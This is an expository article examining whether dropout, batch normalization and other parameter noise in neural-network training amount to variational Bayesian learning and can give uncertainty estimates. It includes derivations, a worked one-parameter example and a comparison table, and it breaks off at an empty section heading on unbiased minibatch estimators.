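# Is the parameter noise of ordinary neural-network training a form of Bayesian learning, and can it be used to estimate uncertainty?

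## Background: parameter noise, posteriors and uncertainty estimates

Parameter noise is random change to the weights, scales or biases of a neural network during training. Engineers add some of it on purpose, because networks trained with noise often do better on new data. The rest is a by-product of methods they adopted for other reasons, mostly speed. Bayesian learning fits a model by finding a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one best setting. A network with noisy parameters also has, loosely speaking, a distribution over its parameters, and since the early 1990s researchers have tried to work out when that loose description is exact. Much of the interest is practical, because if the noise reflects what the data leave uncertain, users of an ordinarily trained network can identify its doubtful predictions with little extra work.

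### Training by maximum likelihood

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, its parameters $w$, and turns an input $x$ into a probability distribution $p(y \mid x, w)$ over possible outputs $y$. Maximum-likelihood training means choosing the parameters that make the training labels as probable as possible. For $N$ training examples this amounts to minimizing the negative log-likelihood:

$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

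*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) points out that the usual training losses are special cases of negative log-likelihood. Cross-entropy corresponds to a categorical distribution over classes, and squared error corresponds to a Gaussian centred on the network's output.

Computing the gradient of $L$ over the whole training set at every step takes too much computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore draws a random minibatch of $M$ examples, computes the gradient on those, and multiplies it by $N/M$. This gives an unbiased estimate of the full gradient, meaning that its average over random minibatches equals the full gradient. SGD then uses this estimate to take a small step downhill.

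### Where the noise comes from

The simplest source of parameter noise is deliberately adding it to the weights. At each step, the training program adds a random number, usually Gaussian, to every weight, computes the gradient of the loss at these noisy weights, and uses it to update the original weights. Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, trained a speech-recognition network of 139,536 weights this way, with a noise standard deviation of 0.075. Its phoneme error rate was 25.4 per cent, compared with 27.1 per cent for the same network trained with plain maximum likelihood.

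Dropout disturbs units instead of weights. In the original version, by Hinton, Srivastava, Krizhevsky and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, each hidden unit drops out with probability 0.5 every time the network sees a training case. This looks like noise in the activations, the intermediate values that a network computes, but Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, rewrite it as noise in the weights. A layer multiplies each input $a_j$ by a weight $\theta_{jk}$ and adds up the products. If a random factor $\xi_j$ multiplies the input, then

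$$(a_j \xi_j)\,\theta_{jk} = a_j\,(\xi_j \theta_{jk}),$$

so one may equally say that all the weights leaving unit $j$ have changed by the same random factor. The factor need not be zero or one. Gaussian dropout draws it from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance $\alpha = p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the dropout rate, and works about as well or better.

Dropout has become rarer in the largest models. Language models usually see their pretraining text only once, so they overfit very little. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) pretrained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout. The models without it reached lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. The researchers still used dropout for fine-tuning, where the network sees the same examples several times.

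Batch normalization adds noise to training as an unintended side effect. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to speed up training. The layer subtracts from each activation its mean $M$ over the minibatch, divides by its standard deviation $S$, and then applies a learned scale and bias. At test time, fixed statistics $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of the whole training set replace $M$ and $S$. During training, the output for one image therefore depends on which other images are in its minibatch. Using running averages during training too would remove this dependence, but according to *Batch Renormalization* (2017), the gradient steps and the normalization would then counteract each other.

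Shekhovtsov and Flach (2018), in *Stochastic Normalizations as Bayesian Learning*, put a size on this effect. They split the training-time output into the test-time output and two random corrections:

$$\frac{x-M}{S} = \left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + V\right)U, \qquad V = \frac{\mu - M}{\sigma}, \quad U = \frac{\sigma}{S}$$

$V$ acts as noise on a bias and $U$ as noise on a scale, so both are parameter noise. If the activations are independent and roughly Gaussian, $V$ has variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the minibatch size times the number of image positions in the layer. In a trained nine-layer image classifier with minibatches of 32, the standard deviation of $U$ ranged from 0.02 to about 0.07, depending on the layer. This is far below the corresponding standard deviation of 1 for dropout at $p = 0.5$.

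Dropout and batch normalization also differ in how often the noise changes. Dropout draws separate noise for each training example, which is called per-example noise. In batch normalization, all the examples in a minibatch share the same $M$ and $S$, so there is only one draw per minibatch.

The last source of parameter noise is minibatch sampling. Each minibatch gives a slightly different gradient, so the parameters vary from step to step. Unlike a dropout mask, which lasts for one computation and leaves the stored weights unchanged, this noise accumulates in the stored weights. With a constant learning rate, the parameters may not converge to a single point and can instead keep moving around a low-loss region. The distribution they settle into over a long run is called the stationary distribution.

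### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

Bayesian learning starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over parameters that expresses what one assumes before seeing the data $D$. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over parameters given the data. With a Gaussian prior, finding its peak, the most probable $w$, is the same as maximum-likelihood training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. But the peak alone does not determine how far from it the parameters could plausibly lie.

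To predict the label of a new input, a Bayesian averages over the whole posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

This integral is the predictive distribution. In practice, one approximates it by Monte Carlo averaging, which means drawing several parameter settings, running the network with each, and averaging the predicted probabilities.

Some authors also use a tempered posterior, formed by raising $p(D \mid w)$ to a power other than 1. A power above 1 amounts to counting the data more than once and makes the posterior narrower, while a power below 1 gives the data less weight and makes it wider.

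Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of any useful size, because $p(D)$ is an integral over every possible setting of the weights.

### Variational learning

Variational learning replaces that integral with an optimization. One picks a simple family of distributions $q_\phi(w)$, for instance an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts its settings $\phi$ (here the means and standard deviations) until $q$ comes as close as possible to the posterior. The distribution $q$ is the approximate posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid D)$ over draws from $q$, which is zero only if the two distributions coincide. Substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior gives

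$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[-\log p(D \mid w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) + \log p(D).$$

The awkward quantity $p(D)$ now stands by itself and does not depend on $\phi$, so the optimizer can ignore it. What remains is the variational objective:

$$F(\phi) = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q_\phi}\big[-\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\big]}_{\text{data term}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{KL term}}$$

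The data term is the ordinary training loss, averaged over parameters drawn from $q$. Left to itself it favours a $q$ with no width at all, because an average of losses is never smaller than the lowest loss, and a $q$ concentrated on the best single setting attains that. The KL term penalizes $q$ for departing from the prior. For one weight with $q = \mathcal{N}(m, s^2)$ and prior $\mathcal{N}(0, s_0^2)$ it equals

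$$\log\frac{s_0}{s} + \frac{m^2 + s^2}{2 s_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The logarithm grows without limit as $s$ shrinks towards zero, which keeps $q$ from collapsing to a point. The balance between the two terms sets the width, so a weight that the data constrain tightly ends with a small $s$, while one that hardly affects the loss stays close to the prior.

Training with noisy weights was justified by compression before it was described in Bayesian terms. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) treats training as sending a message that contains the weights and then the errors the network still makes. Noisy weights take fewer bits to send because they need less precision, and the description length of a noisy weight is exactly the KL divergence between its distribution and the prior. The method computed averages over the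 noise exactly, but only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Graves (2011) sampled the weights instead, which extended the method to almost any network. Blundell and colleagues then made the sampled gradients unbiased and allowed non-Gaussian priors, using about twice as many parameters because each weight has a mean and a spread. Shekhovtsov and Flach (2018) instead started from ordinary training with noise and connected it to variational learning.

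### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the right parameters, which more data can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes themselves, and more data leave it where it was. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the aleatoric kind with a ruler: measure a table again and again and each new reading is as noisy as the one before. The epistemic kind appears when someone trains a classifier on a hundred pictures of dogs and one of a cat, and further pictures of cats cure it. (He also counts a badly chosen model under epistemic uncertainty. Noise in the parameters of one fixed network cannot represent that.)

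Monte Carlo averaging can help distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For example, the averaged prediction for a photograph might be half cat and half dog. If every draw of the parameters gives half and half, the uncertainty is aleatoric under the model. If half of the draws put nearly all the probability on cat and the other half put it on dog, the uncertainty is epistemic. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy is zero when a prediction is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. The quality of this measure depends on the distribution from which the parameters are drawn, so the origin of the noise matters.

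Defining epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data can reduce is convenient but imprecise. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample in which a hidden coin toss fixes the label at input 1. All the training data come from input 0, where the labels are unrelated coin flips. No amount of such data reduces the uncertainty at input 1, but a single observation there removes it. So "more data" has to mean data that bear on the parameter in question.

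### Scoring a prediction

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the predictions a model makes with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent should be correct. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

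$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, and $n$ is the total number. If a bin holds 200 predictions with average confidence 0.9 and 160 of them are right, its accuracy is 0.8 and its gap is 0.1.

A classifier can have a low ECE without giving useful uncertainty estimates. Valdenegro-Toro notes that a classifier that gives every prediction the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which predictions are more likely to be wrong. Binning can also hide calibration errors, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) traces this weakness to the gap between the exact ECE and its binned estimate.

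Negative log-likelihood on test data is harder to make misleadingly good. Each prediction's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label that occurred, which is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means that, on average, only the true probabilities attain the best score. Every proper score splits into a calibration part and a remainder called refinement. *V-ECE* (2026) attributes this decomposition to the forecasting literature. The constant-confidence classifier does well on calibration and badly on refinement, and negative log-likelihood includes both.

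These scores evaluate only the prediction, not the distribution over parameters used to produce it. A single fixed network can be well calibrated without estimating epistemic uncertainty.

### A running example

A problem small enough to solve by hand makes the difference visible. Take $N = 1{,}000$ numbers from a Gaussian with variance 1 and unknown mean $w$, with the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ on $w$. The "network" is a single parameter. Multiplying prior and likelihood and collecting the terms in $w$ gives

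$$p(w \mid D) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(N+1)\,w^2 - 2w\sum_i y_i\Big]\right),$$

which is a Gaussian with mean $\sum_i y_i/1{,}001$ and variance $1/1{,}001$. Its standard deviation is about 0.032. With ten data points it would have been 0.30. Counting each of the thousand points twice, as a tempered posterior might, would give 0.022.

The predictive distribution for the next number has variance $1 + 1/1{,}001$. The 1 is aleatoric uncertainty and the $1/1{,}001$ is epistemic uncertainty, and only the epistemic part falls as $N$ grows.

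Now suppose that someone trains $w$ by gradient descent and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to it at every step. One can average predictions over the resulting distribution of $w$. This distribution is three times as wide as the exact posterior, but the extra width barely affects the predictions. Their variance is 1.010 instead of 1.001, and the negative log-likelihood on new data rises by roughly 0.00002 per point. The extra width matters much more for conclusions about $w$ itself. If the posterior mean is 0.1, the probability that $w$ is negative is less than 0.1 per cent under the exact posterior but 16 per cent under the noise distribution.

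Minibatch sampling and variational learning also give $w$ a width in this example, and we can compare each width with 0.032. We don't have such a reference value for a real network, so we need to ask more generally when training noise can be interpreted as a belief about the parameters.

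## The argument that training with parameter noise is variational learning

The data term of the variational objective is the training loss averaged over random parameters, and training with parameter noise computes the training loss at random parameters. Shekhovtsov and Flach formalized this similarity in a short derivation and concluded that any parameter noise during maximum-likelihood training is "closely related to the variational Bayesian learning". They wanted to explain batch normalization, but the derivation does not depend on the source of the noise.

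### From the KL divergence to a noisy gradient

Take the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior and split it, as before, into the data term, the KL term and the constant $\log p(D)$. Write $\ell_i(w) = -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$ for the loss on example $i$. The data term is a sum over $N$ examples, and such a sum equals $N$ times the average over one example picked at random:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\ell_i(w)\big] = N\; \mathbb{E}_{i,\; w \sim q}\big[\ell_i(w)\big]$$

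The data term is now a single average over two random choices, the example and the parameters. SGD already picks examples at random, so it only has to draw the parameters at random too.

Minimizing the data term requires its gradient with respect to the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of $q$. These two numbers define the distribution over which one averages, so one cannot simply differentiate the loss and average the result. The usual solution is to write the random parameter as a transformation of standard noise:

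$$w = m + s\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The distribution of $\varepsilon$ is fixed, so the derivative can move inside the average. For a single parameter this gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m}: \; N\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_i'(m + s\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial s}: \; N\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,\ell_i'(m + s\varepsilon)\big].$$

The expression inside the first average is the ordinary gradient of the ordinary loss, except that one evaluates it at the perturbed point $m + s\varepsilon$ instead of at $m$. A minibatch of $M$ examples estimates it by

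$$\frac{N}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i'(m + s\,\varepsilon_i).$$

Training with Gaussian weight noise uses this gradient, so it is stochastic gradient descent on the data term with respect to $m$. Shekhovtsov and Flach draw new noise for every example. Sharing one draw across the minibatch would change the variance of the estimate but not its average. Ordinary training never uses the gradient with respect to $s$, because the size of the noise is chosen in advance.

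### The KL term when the noise has a fixed size

The KL term for one weight with prior $\mathcal{N}(0, s_0^2)$ separates into a part that contains $m$ and a part that does not:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{m^2}{2 s_0^2} + \left[\log\frac{s_0}{s} + \frac{s^2}{2 s_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

If $s$ is fixed, the bracket is a constant, and the KL term affects training only through $m^2/(2s_0^2)$. This is weight decay, with coefficient $1/(2Ns_0^2)$ when the loss is averaged over the $N$ examples. So training with Gaussian weight noise of fixed size and this weight decay minimizes the full variational objective over all Gaussians of that width, without approximation.

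Shekhovtsov and Flach note that when $q$ shrinks to a point mass at $m$, the data term becomes the plain negative log-likelihood and the KL term becomes weight decay, which gives ordinary regularized maximum likelihood. The KL term itself is infinite for a point mass, and only its gradient with respect to $m$ has a finite limit. Several of the arguments about dropout also rely on discarding an infinite constant because it doesn't depend on the trained parameters.

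In the running example with 1,000 numbers, suppose that the noise on $w$ has standard deviation 0.1 and that the weight decay matches the prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. Minimizing the objective gives $m = \sum_i y_i / 1{,}001$, which is exactly the posterior mean. The KL divergence between $q$ and the posterior is then 3.35, the lowest possible for a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. It would be zero if the standard deviation were 0.032. So the training is variational learning, but the standard deviation of $q$ is chosen by hand, not learned.

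### Batch normalization as a random scale and bias

Nobody chooses the noise in batch normalization directly, so one first has to work out its distribution. Shekhovtsov and Flach derive it for the shift noise $V$ and the scale noise $U$ from their assumption of independent Gaussian activations. Textbook results about sample means and variances give

$$V \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{1}{n}\right), \qquad U \sim \sqrt{n}\;\chi^{-1}_{n-1}, \qquad n = kz,$$

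where $k$ is the minibatch size and $z$ the number of image positions in the layer. The inverse chi distribution $\chi^{-1}_{n-1}$ is the distribution of one divided by the root of a sum of $n-1$ squared standard Gaussians. For large $n$, $U$ has a mean close to 1 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$. $V$ and $U$ are independent of each other, and neither distribution contains the network's weights.

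To check the model, they passed random minibatches of several sizes through a trained network, exactly as in training, and recorded the batch statistics in every layer. In a unit with $2 \times 2$ positions and 32 images per minibatch, the batch variance closely followed the predicted chi-squared distribution. The variance of the normalized output fell in proportion to $1/k$ in all layers, but only roughly in proportion to $1/z$, because neighbouring positions in an image are correlated. The input layer deviated most from the $1/z$ prediction.

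The first layer has roughly $30 \times 30$ positions, so $n$ is close to 29,000 and the formula predicts a standard deviation of about 0.004 for $U$. They measured 0.05, about twelve times as large. The layer has far fewer than $n$ independent values, but the dependence on minibatch size still holds because the images are independent of one another.

The general shape of the noise is better supported, because two other groups examined it in their own networks. Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*, derived approximately Gaussian distributions for the batch mean and standard deviation and compared them with recorded statistics. Atanov, Ashukha and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Batch Normalization*, found that a Gaussian for the mean and a log-normal for the standard deviation fitted the batch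 statistics of a small digit classifier well.

The next step is to move the noise into the parameters. Write $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the layer's learned scale and bias, and $h$ for the test-time normalized activation. The training-time output is then

$$(h + V)\,U\gamma + \beta = (h + B)\,S, \qquad S = U\gamma, \quad B = V + \frac{\beta}{U\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is a layer with a random scale $S$ and a random bias $B$. Their joint distribution is the approximate posterior, while the weights $w$ have a point mass. For the prior, Shekhovtsov and Flach choose distributions for $U$ and $V$ and pass them through the same mapping. A KL divergence does not change when one re-expresses both distributions in new variables, so

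$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(S,B)\,\|\,p(S,B)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(U)\,\|\,p(U)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(V)\,\|\,p(V)\big).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the trained parameters, and their Proposition 1 follows from this. If the noise model is accurate, training with batch normalization is equivalent to variational learning with fixed $q(U)$ and $q(V)$ and a uniform prior for each unit's weight vector on the sphere $\lVert w \rVert = 1$. The sphere is a natural choice because normalization cancels the length of $w$. The authors state that batch normalization optimizes only the data term and that they treat the KL term as constant.

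The weak point is the prior. The mapping from $(U, V)$ to $(S, B)$ contains $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which change at every training step, so the prior on $S$ and $B$ changes with them. Bayes' rule requires a prior fixed before seeing the data, and Teye and colleagues state in their own derivation that a prior cannot depend on the trained parameters. A possible repair is to treat only $U$ and $V$ as random and fit $w$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by maximum likelihood. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) discusses the same repair for dropout. The repair gives a valid approximate posterior for the noise variables, but the weights have no posterior and may overfit.

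Proposition 1 also requires the noise distributions to stay fixed. Shekhovtsov and Flach observed that the standard deviations of $U$ and $V$ grew during training by a factor of up to 5, with the largest growth in the final layer. This is evidence against the proposition as stated. In the noise model, these standard deviations depend only on $n$, which did not change, so the activations must have become more correlated or less Gaussian during training. Shekhovtsov and Flach nevertheless count the growth in favour of the Bayesian reading, since the noise also increases when they learn its size by variational optimization.

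### Weight decay as the KL term

Teye and colleagues start from the same noise but account for the KL term differently. Their random parameters are the batch means and standard deviations themselves, and $q$ is the distribution that random minibatches give them. Practitioners usually add a penalty $\Omega(\theta)$ on the trained parameters $\theta$ to the average loss. The variational objective has the KL term in that place, so the two training procedures agree if

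$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta\,\|\,p\big) = N\tau\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\Omega(\theta),$$

where $\tau$ is the precision (one over the variance) of the noise in the labels, which they set to 1 for classification.

One way to satisfy this is to use no penalty and let $N$ go to infinity, since the KL term then becomes negligible beside the data term. The other is to keep weight decay, $\Omega = \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$, and look for a prior that produces it. They find one under these conditions:

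- the normalization layers have no learned scale and shift;
- the inputs to each layer are uncorrelated;
- every layer has batch normalization;
- the training set and the minibatches are both large.

They work this out for fully connected layers only. The resulting prior is an infinitely wide Gaussian for each batch mean and a zero-mean Gaussian with variance $1/(2N\tau\lambda)$ for each batch standard deviation.

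This prior is odd because it places half its probability below zero, although a standard deviation is never negative. It also narrows as the training set grows, whereas an assumption made before seeing the data should not depend on the number of examples. The derivation becomes accurate as the minibatch size $M$ grows, but the batch mean has variance $\sigma^2/M$, so the noise disappears in the same limit.

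Shekhovtsov and Flach object to the penalty itself. Because normalization cancels the length of $w$, one can always shrink $w$ and reduce the penalty without changing the network's output, so the penalized problem has no minimum. They take this as a sign that some of the approximations behind the weight-decay interpretation are poor. In their own training they rescale $w$ to length 1 after each step. Teye and colleagues offer a way around the problem, since their formulas would yield a custom penalty for any Gaussian prior, but their experiments use ordinary weight decay because it is popular.

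The practical product of this argument is Monte Carlo batch normalization. To predict the label of a new input, one

1. draws a random minibatch from the training data, of the same size as in training;
2. computes the mean and standard deviation of that minibatch in every normalization layer;
3. runs the new input through the network with these statistics;
4. repeats this $T$ times and averages the outputs.

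The spread of the $T$ outputs estimates epistemic uncertainty, and for regression one adds $1/\tau$ for the noise in the labels. Teye and colleagues used 500 repetitions in their regression experiments. The method changes neither the network nor its training, so it works on existing networks. The minibatch size has to match the one used in training because it sets the width of $q$, and a larger one would give narrower uncertainty estimates from the same weights. Prediction also requires the training data, or at least stored batch statistics.

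### The same noise without a posterior

Atanov and colleagues derive a nearly identical procedure without any posterior over parameters. In their model, the batch mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are hidden random variables that take part in producing each label. The model's prediction is an average over them:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\sigma}\big[p_\theta(y \mid x, \mu, \sigma)\big]$$

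Maximum likelihood for this model maximizes the logarithm of that average. Training with batch normalization instead maximizes the average of the logarithm, which is never larger (Jensen's inequality), so it maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The weights are ordinary fitted parameters, with no prior and no KL term.

At test time, Atanov and colleagues also average over random batch statistics. They draw these statistics from the fitted Gaussian and log-normal distributions to avoid running whole minibatches, and call the method stochastic batch normalization.

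The two readings share a training loss because the data term sums a separate average for each example. This sum is the same whether all examples depend on one unknown setting of the parameters or each example has its own random draw. The averaged prediction means something very different in each case, though. If each label has its own draw, the spread of predictions across draws is part of how labels arise and does not indicate whether the weights are right. Only the KL term could distinguish the two readings, and ordinary batch normalization does not have one. The training procedure alone therefore cannot show whether its noise represents epistemic uncertainty.

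### Dropout

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) made the best-known argument of this kind in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. They claim that a network with dropout before every weight layer is "mathematically equivalent" to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a deep Gaussian process feeds the output of each one into the next.

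Their approximate posterior for the weight matrix of layer $i$ is

$$W_i = M_i \,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\pi),$$

where $M_i$ is the matrix that training adjusts and $\pi$ is the probability of keeping a unit. Drawing from this distribution sets random columns of the matrix to zero, which is exactly what dropout does. One draw per training example turns the data term into the ordinary dropout loss.

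The KL term takes more work, because $q$ consists of isolated points. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani replace each point by a narrow Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The weights leaving a unit then follow a mixture of two Gaussians, one around their trained values and one around zero. For a Gaussian prior with variance $1/l^2$, a large number of hidden units and a small $\sigma$, the KL term is approximately

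$$\frac{\pi l^2}{2}\,\lVert M_i \rVert^2 + \text{terms that depend only on } \sigma \text{ and } l.$$

This is weight decay again, now multiplied by the probability of keeping a unit. The remaining terms become infinite as $\sigma$ goes to zero. Gal and Ghahramani answer that a computer has limited precision. If $\sigma$ is $10^{-33}$, samples from the narrow Gaussians are effectively zero and $\log\sigma$ is about $-76$, a finite constant that does not affect training.

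Monte Carlo dropout follows directly. One leaves dropout switched on at test time, runs the input through the network $T$ times with new masks and averages the outputs. For regression, the predictive variance is the variance of the $T$ outputs plus $1/\tau$, and matching the two weight-decay terms gives

$$\tau = \frac{\pi l^2}{2N\lambda}.$$

For example, with $N = 1{,}000$, $\pi = 0.9$, $l = 1$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, $\tau$ is 4.5, which adds 0.22 to the variance of every prediction. This added variance is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and it follows from settings that a person chose.

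Gal and Ghahramani (2015) put the prior directly on the weights of a neural network in a companion paper, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, and no longer need the Gaussian process. They also point out that image classifiers of the time typically used dropout only in the last few layers, which amounts to a distribution over the weights of those layers alone. A Bayesian treatment of the whole network needs dropout after the convolutional layers as well.

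Kingma and colleagues fitted Gaussian dropout into the same scheme. If the noise factors are independent for each weight, a weight with trained value $\theta$ has the approximate posterior $\mathcal{N}(\theta, \alpha\theta^2)$. Gaussian dropout has no weight decay of its own, so for an exact match the KL term must not depend on $\theta$. Kingma and colleagues show that only one prior achieves this, the log-uniform prior, which is flat in $\log|w|$ and so has density proportional to $1/|w|$. With this prior and $w = \theta\xi$,

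$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log|w|\big] - H(w) + \text{const}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\log|w|\big] = \log|\theta| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log|\xi|\big], \qquad H(w) = \log|\theta| + H(\xi),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The two copies of $\log|\theta|$ cancel, and what remains depends only on the noise.

Hron and colleagues, including Ghahramani, found a fault in each construction. The prior density $1/|w|$ has an infinite integral near zero. If the likelihood is continuous and positive at $w = 0$, as it generally is for standard networks, its product with this prior cannot be normalized, so the posterior that $q$ is supposed to approximate doesn't exist. Even logistic regression with one weight and one observation has this problem.

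Cutting off the prior at very small and very large values does not help. In the same one-weight example, the posterior mean can tend to zero, to any positive number or to infinity, depending on how the limits are widened. Hron and colleagues conclude that the method should be described as penalized maximum likelihood, and that its uncertainty estimates lack the usual Bayesian interpretation.

*Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) proves that Gaussian dropout at a fixed rate is also consistent with a hierarchical prior, whose own parameters have a prior. Using this prior may remove the objection to the log-uniform prior, but not the more general objection that the argument takes the dropout rate as given.

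For ordinary dropout with a Gaussian prior, the posterior exists but the KL divergence is undefined, because the approximate posterior puts all its probability on a finite set of points and a Gaussian gives any such set probability zero. Hron and colleagues studied two proposed remedies, which were to add a little Gaussian noise to the points or to restrict both distributions to a fine grid. As the noise shrinks or the grid becomes finer, the KL divergence goes to infinity. But if a suitable constant is subtracted at each noise level or grid spacing, both remedies give the same finite limit, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. Gal and Ghahramani's weight decay has the same gradient as this limit, so their training objective is sound as an optimization problem.

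The ordinary variational objective gives a bound on $\log p(D)$, which one can use to compare priors, but the quasi-KL objective does not. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why users of dropout have to choose the prior's settings by trial on validation data. The quasi-KL objective also leaves open whether the best $q$ of this kind is close to the posterior in any useful sense. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue that it is not. They contend that Monte Carlo dropout changes the Bayesian model, and that the separate peaks in its predictions come from its design and are absent from the true predictive distribution. Gal and Ghahramani had presented those peaks as a property of the uncertainty estimate.

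### The best case for the equivalence

These objections concern particular priors and limits, some of which a defender can give up. The core argument is that the variational objective $F$ and the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior differ only by a constant, so any training step that lowers $F$ lowers the divergence by the same amount. If noisy training with weight decay follows the gradient of $F$, then it fits an approximate posterior, whether or not the person training the network intends it. The stored weights and the rule for generating the noise fully specify this approximate posterior. Averaging predictions over the noise is then the natural way to use the network, and it requires no more parameters than ordinary training.

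Fixing the width of $q$ in advance makes the approximation crude, but this is not a good objection, because every variational method restricts $q$ to some family. Blundell and colleagues restricted it to independent Gaussians for each weight, and few people would deny that their method is variational learning. Fixed-size noise gives a smaller family, and a critic has to show that its best member is too far from the posterior for the purpose at hand.

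The argument has also improved practice. Gal and Ghahramani found that the standard test-time shortcut for dropout, which scales the weights and runs the network once, works badly when dropout follows convolutional layers. The Bayesian reading suggested averaging over masks instead, and they found that this solves the problem. This success does not show that the masks are draws from a posterior, because a model like that of Atanov and colleagues would justify the same averaging without that assumption.

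### What "equivalent" assumes in each version

In every version of the argument, the equivalence is between the gradients of the training loss and the variational objective with respect to the parameters that ordinary training adjusts. The versions differ in which parameters are random, how they treat the KL term and how much they assume.

| Version | Random quantities | KL term becomes | Assumptions |
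|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian weight noise of fixed size | All noisy weights | Weight decay | A Gaussian prior whose variance matches the weight decay; noise of the same size throughout training |
| Gaussian dropout, Kingma and colleagues | Weights, with noise proportional to their size | A constant | A log-uniform prior, which generally gives no valid posterior; independent noise for each weight, although dropout gives all weights leaving a unit the same factor; a fixed dropout rate |
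| Ordinary dropout, Gal and Ghahramani | Whole columns of each weight matrix, kept or set to zero | Weight decay | Many hidden units; dropout before every weight layer; weight decay scaled by the probability of keeping a unit; removal of an infinite constant |
| Batch normalization, Shekhovtsov and Flach | The scale and bias of each unit | A constant | Independent Gaussian activations; noise distributions that do not change during training; weight vectors of length 1; a prior that moves with the learned scale and bias |
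| Batch normalization, Teye and colleagues | Batch means and standard deviations | Weight decay | No learned scale and shift; uncorrelated inputs; normalization in every layer; large training set and minibatches; a separate draw for each example |

The last assumption in the table is not literally true, because all examples in a minibatch share the same statistics. Teye and colleagues argue that over many epochs each example appears in so many different minibatches that its draws behave as if they were independent.

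When weight decay replaces the KL term, the equivalence also assumes that the weight decay expresses a prior, but in practice people tune it. Teye and colleagues searched a grid from 0.1 down to $10^{-15}$, kept the value with the lowest cross-validation error, and then chose $\tau$ by numerical optimization. One can always compute the prior that corresponds to the tuned value, but that prior was chosen using the data.

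## Unbiased minibatch estimators and what they estimate

At each step, training estimates the gradient of the variational objective from a few random examples and a few random draws of noise. Under weak conditions this estimate is unbiased, and papers on dropout and batch normalization often cite this to support a Bayesian interpretation. However, the quantity being estimated is not always the same from paper to paper.

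### Why the estimator is unbiased

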